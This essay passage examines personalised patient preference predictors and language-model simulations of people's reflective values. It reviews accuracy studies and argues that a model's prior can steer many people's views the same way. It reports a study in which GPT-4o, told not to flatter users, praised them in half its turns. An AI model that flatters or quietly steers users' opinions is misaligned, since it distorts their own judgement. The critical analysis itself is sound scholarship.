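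Existing studies are mixed on whether people do better by reading the evidence themselves. The review that Shalowitz and colleagues describe found that surrogates who had discussed treatment preferences with the patient were no more accurate, and *I Wish I Knew* also reports little benefit from such conversations. But the dementia review includes two small studies in which surrogates did better after discussing preferences or hearing the patient talk about their values. Researchers could test Marchegiani's tool directly by giving some surrogates the retrieved passages, some a model's prediction, some both and some neither.

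Her objection that models lose the context of a remark applies to fine-tuning, but most of the digital twins described earlier received the record in a prompt, which can keep every date and recipient. Marchegiani replies that years of messages would not fit in a prompt. But the search tool could choose passages for a model to reason from, and families could see both the passages and the conclusion. This would keep most of what she values in retrieval, as long as families didn't skip to the conclusion.

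### When the record is silent

The fourth premise is closer to the truth but too strong. Park and colleagues' interviews improved predictions even on survey questions that seemed unrelated to them, so a record can hold useful information that a reader would miss. But in Ahn and colleagues' analysis, a model recovered only about a tenth of the person-by-item signal. For a medical choice unlike anything the patient discussed, most of the answer would probably come from the model's own tendencies (the simulator prior).

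General patterns can still help when a search of the person's record finds nothing and someone has to decide. A surrogate's guess was no more accurate than one rule applied to everybody. Shalowitz and colleagues cite a national survey in which 75% of 1,311 adults would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. A family with nothing else to go on might reasonably want to know that.

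But they should hear it as a fact about other people. So when the record doesn't cover the question, the original Patient Preference Predictor seems better than the personalised one. It would use real survey answers instead of a language model's defaults, and nobody would mistake its output for the patient's words.

### Earp and colleagues' reply to their critics

In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) answered the published objections a month before Marchegiani's paper appeared. They respond to Starke and Jox's warning, close to Marchegiani's fourth premise, that a model may fall back on its original training. They consider this a technical problem, because developers can control how strongly the patient's text affects the model by choosing how much of the model to retrain and for how long.

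Training the model longer on the person's text helps if the text contains evidence about the decision that the model underuses, but it can't supply evidence that isn't there. In Alice's case, more training could reinforce the older view that fills most of her messages.

The reply also suggests that a P4 could give reasons. For example, it might cite an email that a patient called John wrote on a certain day in 1990 to a friend whose father could no longer communicate after a stroke, saying that he would never want to be kept alive like that. Relatives could then judge how much the email mattered. But this reason is useful because of the email, which a search tool could find and link to. A fine-tuned model might invent an equally specific one.

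Earp and colleagues make a stronger case when they compare the P4 with current practice. Surrogates make many mistakes and find the decisions distressing, and some patients have no surrogate. Earp and colleagues want families to treat the P4 as one source of evidence and to be free to ignore it. Starke and Jox doubt that this freedom would last, since families would find it hard to overrule a tool known to be more accurate than they are.

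Both sides of the debate misread Park and colleagues' result of about 85%, which measures the simulations' accuracy relative to how consistently people repeated their own answers. Earp and colleagues cite it and argue that accuracy like that would be much better than most surrogates manage. Marchegiani treats nearly the same figure, 84%, as the share of preferences the simulations got right. The interview simulations' plain accuracy was 69.4% in the revised study. Even that can't be compared with the surrogates' 68%, because the survey questions had different numbers of options and the answers had no life-or-death consequences.

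To test a P4 properly, Earp and colleagues propose giving hypothetical cases to people who can still make their own decisions, then comparing their answers with predictions from the P4 and from surrogates. Where possible, researchers would also study people shortly before they lose the ability to decide, and again if they recover it.

Their account of what the P4 should predict makes such a test harder to interpret. They don't want it to reproduce a choice that comes from panic or weakness of will. If a patient refused injections only because of a morbid fear of needles, the P4 should recommend the treatment that fits the patient's deeper values. This makes the P4 more like Railton's adviser than an ordinary forecast. But a test that compares predictions with what people say they would choose would count the P4 as wrong whenever it disregarded the fear. Researchers would need to let people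 reconsider their answers before scoring the predictions against them.

### Asking people before they fall ill

Newer systems question people while they can still answer. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* describes one under development in Singapore. It presents a person with a series of medical scenarios, learns how much they value things such as comfort, independence and living longer, and tracks how these priorities change between situations. It then suggests treatments for new scenarios and shows which values led to each suggestion. An early prototype agreed with participants 86.7% of the time. In August 2026, Thiha and colleagues reported that a model that first questioned people about varied medical dilemmas did better than human surrogates, whose accuracy they put at 68%.

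Neither comparison shows that the simulation is responsible. The 68% average comes from other people answering other questions. On an easy set of dilemmas, surrogates might do much better, and so might guessing the most common answer. "Agreement" could also mean that participants accepted a suggestion after seeing it, which is an easier test than predicting a choice they had already made. The questioning also produces evidence that surrogates in the older studies never had. A fair test would give each participant's own surrogate the same answers the model received.

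A test of whether a simulation adds anything to a person's own answers would also give those answers to a simple formula. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) did this for decisions about which patient should receive a transplant. Showing language models 20 of a person's earlier decisions hardly improved their predictions of the person's other decisions. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 decisions was right 82% of the time, or 76% in a version of the task that allowed for indecision. The 20 decisions therefore contained plenty of information about the person that the language models failed to use.

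Tina Cheng and colleagues had better results with GPT-4 in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, where it predicted about 70% of treatment choices. In one experiment, its accuracy rose from 53% with five sample questions to 64% with ten, then levelled off. This is evidence that a model can learn from a person's answers, but it doesn't show that it learns more than a formula would. Together, the two studies support asking the person questions more than they support simulating them. A language model may still be useful for writing the scenarios, or for a decision described in words that a formula can't handle.

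Asking people about their wishes has the same practical weakness as an advance directive, a document in which people state their treatment wishes beforehand: many never get round to it. Mertes, one of the critics Earp and colleagues answer, argues that directives are a simpler tool that would do the job without a P4 (personalized patient preference predictor). Earp and colleagues reply that too few people complete one, despite decades of encouragement, and that no directive covers every situation. They like another critic's suggestion that a P4 could draft a directive for the person to correct while they still can. The person could then spot errors that come from the model's own tendencies.

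For Ana, Marchegiani's tool would return the passages about stroke patients beside those about triage, without a number. That would fairly represent what her record contains and be a useful check on any model that predicted a 62. But Ana has not done the reading, so no search could find a statement of what she thinks after it. A person or a model would have to infer her reflective view from the passages. Ana, unlike Alice, can still say what she thinks of the result.

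## Whether an answer filled in by the model can be the person's own view

Suppose Ana really does spend a year reading about insect minds and then gives 62, exactly as the model predicted. The prediction was right, but the model would have predicted nearly the same number for any retired nurse. One argument for refusing to call such a prediction Ana's own view goes like this:

1. Facts about a person fix that person's reflective view.
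2. When the imagined situation is far from the record, the simulator prior largely fixes the simulated answer.
3. The simulator prior is not a fact about the person.
4. So the simulated answer is not the person's reflective view, even if the two happen to match.

The claim about remote situations is empirical, and the evidence for it is fairly good when the record contains nothing relevant to the question. The other two premises are philosophical and easier to dispute.

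Even if the argument succeeds, simulations are still useful, because a prior that reflects what people think can be evidence about Ana. But evidence about her view is not the view itself, just as a pollster's correct prediction of her vote from her age and postcode would not count as her ballot. The argument therefore matters a great deal to a council that wants to record Ana as a supporter of insect welfare spending, though little to a researcher who wants a forecast.

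### Whether Ana has one reflective view

The argument assumes, as idealised adviser theories do, that there is a reflective view for the model to get right or wrong. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, doubts that such a view always exists. He contrasts people with a robot whose one goal, making paperclips, sits in a fixed place in its program. However much the robot learns, a programmer can check that the goal is still there. People have no separate place for their values, which are tangled up with their beliefs and habits. Reflection is supposed to make this tangle coherent, but different ways of reflecting may produce different results.

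In one of his examples, a novel containing no falsehoods or errors of logic regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist who knows this has to decide whether ideal reflection includes reading it. The book would look like brainwashing to them before they read it and like insight afterwards. Even someone who would eventually read everything might reach different conclusions depending on what they read first.

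Something would have to determine the right way to reflect, and Carlsmith finds problems with each candidate. Giving people all the facts doesn't settle how they should weigh a simple principle against a strong intuition. Their present opinions about how to reflect may conflict or be mistaken. Appealing to the opinions they would have after reflecting is circular, and it rules out very little, since people brainwashed thoroughly enough would approve of it.

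Suppose Ana would end her year at 75 if she started with a popular book about bees, and at 35 if she started with a report on what welfare rules would cost farmers. If nothing about her favours either starting point, a model that answers 62 has picked one number from a range, rather than misreported a hidden one. An answer of 95 would still be wrong, because she wouldn't end there however the year went. Carlsmith accepts limits of this kind. He doubts that many of his possible idealised selves would devote themselves to eating bricks, though he expects them to disagree about a lot.

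However, his doubts apply less to Ana's year of reading than to unlimited reflection. Ana would choose her own first book, and facts about her make some choices more likely than others. If she would start with the farming report four times out of five, a confident forecast of 75 is a bad one. So for a year of ordinary reading, the claim that facts about Ana fix her view is roughly right, as long as "view" can mean a set of probabilities. The claim looks much weaker for what she would think after reflecting for as long as possible, because that question leaves open what kind of reflection counts.

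### When selecting an answer becomes steering

When the facts about Ana leave several answers open, a model that picks one can be steering, even if each answer it gives is defensible. Suppose 35 and 75 are equally faithful to her. She can't complain that either one misrepresents her, and that would also be true if a coin toss chose between them. But across many people, a coin would land on each side about equally often, while a model with a prior of 70 would pick the higher answer nearly every time. Whoever trained the model would then have settled all the cases that people's own values leave open, perhaps without meaning to.

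The choice of model has the same effect. In *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, the equation that usually best described agents run on Gemini 3.7 Flash moved their opinions towards a common point, while the best one for Claude Sonnet 5 pushed opinions towards the extremes. The spread of opinions among agents run on GPT-4.1 rose from 0.47 to 0.60 without the agents hearing from anyone else. A researcher who used one of these models to find out whether people would agree on reflection would partly decide the result by choosing that model.

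The model can avoid choosing one conclusion for Ana by reporting the range of conclusions and how she might reach each end of it. Ana could then see that her answer depends on where she starts, and think about which starting point she trusts. Carlsmith would go further. He thinks that even a single, well-defined idealised self has no automatic authority, and that people have to decide how far to defer to it, as they would with any adviser. On his view, Ana would still have to decide how far to defer to a perfect simulation of herself.

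### Books, friends and chance

There is a different objection to the claim that the prior isn't a fact about the person. A book about bees, a friend's enthusiasm or a documentary isn't a fact about Ana either, but any of them could shape her view, and people would still call it hers. *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* (Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) argues that people often have no settled values before they choose, and that their choices and circumstances help to create the values they end up with. If outside influences help form anyone's values, it seems arbitrary to exclude a language model.

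The best reply is that a book's influence can become part of Ana's view because the book gives her something to accept or reject. The prior affects the model's 62 without Ana reading or considering anything, so its influence can't become part of her view, at least while she hasn't seen the prediction.

This reply no longer works once Ana has seen the prediction, because the prediction then influences her too. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon*, describes how people who think an AI system knows them better than they know themselves may accept a false claim about their own values, which may then come true because they believed it. If a model tells Ana that she will end up at 62, she may read with that number in mind and finish near it. Lang replies that advertisers, political campaigns, friends and family already push people around, often with less consent.

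The influence of family, friends and reading differs from a model's in some ways that matter, though only in degree. These influences vary from person to person, and people choose many of them and can argue back. But nobody chooses their parents, a whole town may read one newspaper, and a user can argue with a chatbot. Still, a chatbot can discuss values individually with millions of people, which no newspaper has ever done.

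### The same pull on a thousand people

Suppose 1,000 people would reach varied views on insect welfare spending if they thought about it without a model. In the third column below, they all talk to the same assistant during their year of reading, and each person's view moves a fifth of the way toward 70. In the last column, nobody reads anything, and a researcher instead simulates their answers with a weight of 0.2 on the person and 0.8 on a prior of 70, as in Ana's far question.

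| People | View without a model | View after a shared pull | Simulated view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 | 22 | 58 |
| 200 | 30 | 38 | 62 |
| 200 | 50 | 54 | 66 |
| 200 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| 200 | 90 | 86 | 74 |
| **Average** | 50 | 54 | 66 |

Nobody who talks to the assistant moves more than 12 points, and most people might not notice a change that small. But the number in favour (above 50) rises from 400 to 600, which turns an even split into a clear majority. In the simulation, all 1,000 are in favour.

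Friends could move people just as far without this result. If everyone moved a fifth of the way towards a randomly chosen friend, and the friends' views were as varied as their own, the average move would be 6.4 points instead of 5.6. But the moves would mostly cancel out, leaving the average view near 50 and the two sides about equal. Someone looking only at Ana couldn't tell these cases apart, because the harm, if any, is to the population.

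A model can pull people's views towards the same position without having a political leaning. In the simulations in *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026), a model instructed to be neutral drew groups with more extreme views towards the middle. That is still a pull towards a particular position, even if some people would welcome it.

An experiment suggests that a model can also influence people's views beyond the topic of a conversation. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) compared models that favoured either strict moral rules or the best overall consequences. Both kinds of model shifted participants' moral leanings in the model's direction. The shift towards strict rules appeared to make people more negative about every policy the researchers asked about, while the shift towards consequences had no clear effect on their policy views.

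Lang expects many separate personalised assistants to be less risky than one centralised system. But if they all run on the same model, they may still influence people's views in the same direction, even after being personalised. Using models from several companies might add little variety. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), people talked to one of six models about political questions, and the models had very similar effects on their beliefs. By contrast, the opinions of simulated citizens depend heavily on which model is used to simulate them.

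*DeliberationBench* also found that the changes in people's views correlated with the changes in real deliberative polls. So the six models may share a leaning, or they may all present arguments that move most people in the same direction whoever presents them. If the second explanation is right, good reflection would produce some of the movement towards 70 in the example anyway. Even then, Leibo and colleagues would be wary of making agreement the goal, because they suspect that doing so tends to involve one group imposing its values on others.

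### Leaving the conclusion to Ana

A researcher could instead ask the model only for facts and arguments, and let Ana decide what she thinks. The model may be good at supplying these, according to the paper on the nuclear-reactor simulation. Ana's number would then be hers in the same way as a view she had formed from books. Several proposals work roughly like this, but some leave the model more to do than others.

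Giubilini and colleagues defend personalised models as aids to self-knowledge. Their hypothetical system, iSAGE, would learn from a person's writings and past behaviour and point out patterns in them. In their example, Alex cares deeply about her family, but her calendar shows longer and longer gaps between visits. The system would explain its reasoning and how confident it was. Alex could reject its description of her, and deciding to do so would make her think about what she values.

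The model's prior has little influence when the system reports dates from a calendar, but more when it infers that someone who made Alex's choices probably values her career over loyalty. Giubilini and colleagues also imagine iSAGE forecasting how a person's priorities will change after events that person hasn't yet experienced, which would be another case of Ana's far question. They call this use highly speculative and acknowledge that such a system might produce self-fulfilling prophecies.

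Lang proposes an adviser that keeps two models of its user, one of the person as they are and one of the person they hope to become. This gets difficult when the user disowns a value. For example, a vegetarian might accept meat from a generous host and then say that she never cared much about animals. She may have changed her mind or be making excuses, or the adviser may have been wrong about her. The adviser would excuse every lapse if it always believed her, and would hold her to values she had outgrown if it never did.

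Lang's solution is co-reasoning, in which the adviser and the user must give each other reasons. The adviser can ask for a fuller explanation when a change is sudden and large, but it can't veto the change. This is meant to protect people from "value hijacking", where the system takes over what they value. Co-reasoning is also Lang's answer to the philosopher Matthieu Queloz, who objects that a personalised model tries to predict something the person has to decide. Co-reasoning leaves that decision to the person. However, Lang's adviser would still give users its prediction of what they would say to themselves if they were more like the person they wished to be. For Ana, that is a simulated reflective view, although she could argue with it before anyone treated it as hers.

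In *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, Revel and Pénigaud (2025) describe a group tool called AI Reflectors. A model first talks to each person privately, asks them to examine their opinion and may offer opposing arguments or other people's experiences. It then summarises where the group agrees and disagrees. Revel and Pénigaud argue that a group has no single will for a procedure to discover, much as Carlsmith argues about individuals, so they want these summaries to inform decisions but never settle them.

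### A test of guided reflection

Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, tested the effect of a private conversation with a chatbot. They randomly assigned 1,173 Americans to spend seven minutes with a chatbot that asked neutral questions about a policy, to write down their thoughts without help, or to watch an unrelated video. Before any group discussion, 30.1% of the chatbot users changed their rating of the policy, compared with 23.0% of the writers and 17.4% of those who watched the video. Everyone then discussed the policy in groups of three, and by the end, ratings in all three conditions had changed by about the same amount and in the same direction.

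Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbot didn't systematically steer people. The result is encouraging, but they compared directions only after the group discussion, which could have hidden an earlier push. The gap between the most extreme members also narrowed more in groups that had used the chatbot, by 0.56 points on a seven-point scale compared with 0.37 in the video groups. This might be because those groups had better discussions, or because all three members had talked to the same model and it had pulled them in the same direction.

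The chatbot groups' discussions also received higher marks for quality, but the marks came from Gemma 4 31B, the same model that had guided the reflection. Checks against another model and human judges supported the marks, though some of the improvement could still come from people learning to argue in a way that Gemma rates highly. Writing without help wasn't a neutral baseline either, because the people who did it ended that stage with slightly more extreme views than those who had watched the video.

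Instructions to be neutral may also fail without anyone noticing. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2026) examined 17,930 conversation turns from a trial in which GPT-4o guided people's reflections on their careers. The model followed rules that were easy to check, such as a limit on reply length. Despite instructions not to flatter people and to challenge them gently, it praised them in half of its turns and almost never challenged them.

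The praise was not linked to how people fared, but pressure to decide was. The people whom the model pressed most often had the most doubts about their careers at the end. Their doubts could have led to the pressure, because the model asked again when people hesitated, and hesitant people probably had more doubts to begin with. Either way, the people in this trial drew their own conclusions, but the model's habits shaped the conversations that led to them.

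### Moving the prior's influence to the choice of arguments

When Ana reaches the conclusion herself, the model's prior no longer supplies her answer, but it can still affect which arguments she hears. Lang similarly doubts that advisers that only ask questions can be completely open about values, because something has to determine which questions and objections they raise.

Suppose a model could give Ana ten good arguments for spending money on insect welfare and ten against, but the conversation has room for only five, and each one moves her number by 3 points. Four arguments for and one against would raise her number by 9 points, and the reverse mix would lower it by 9. Her number would end up 18 points higher after the first conversation than after the second, even if every statement in both was true.

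This is still better than a simulated answer, because Ana can reread the arguments, check them and ask for the other side, whereas she can't inspect the prior behind a 62. But she can't easily notice an argument that nobody mentioned. Taking arguments from people who disagree with each other, as well as from a model, would help. Revel and Pénigaud also suggest involving professional facilitators, who are trained to spot when one side of a discussion is getting too little attention.

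A researcher who still wants to show Ana the model's prediction should ask for her own number first. If she says 40 and then changes it to 58 after seeing the model's prediction of 62, both answers are hers, but only the first can be used to check the model's prediction.
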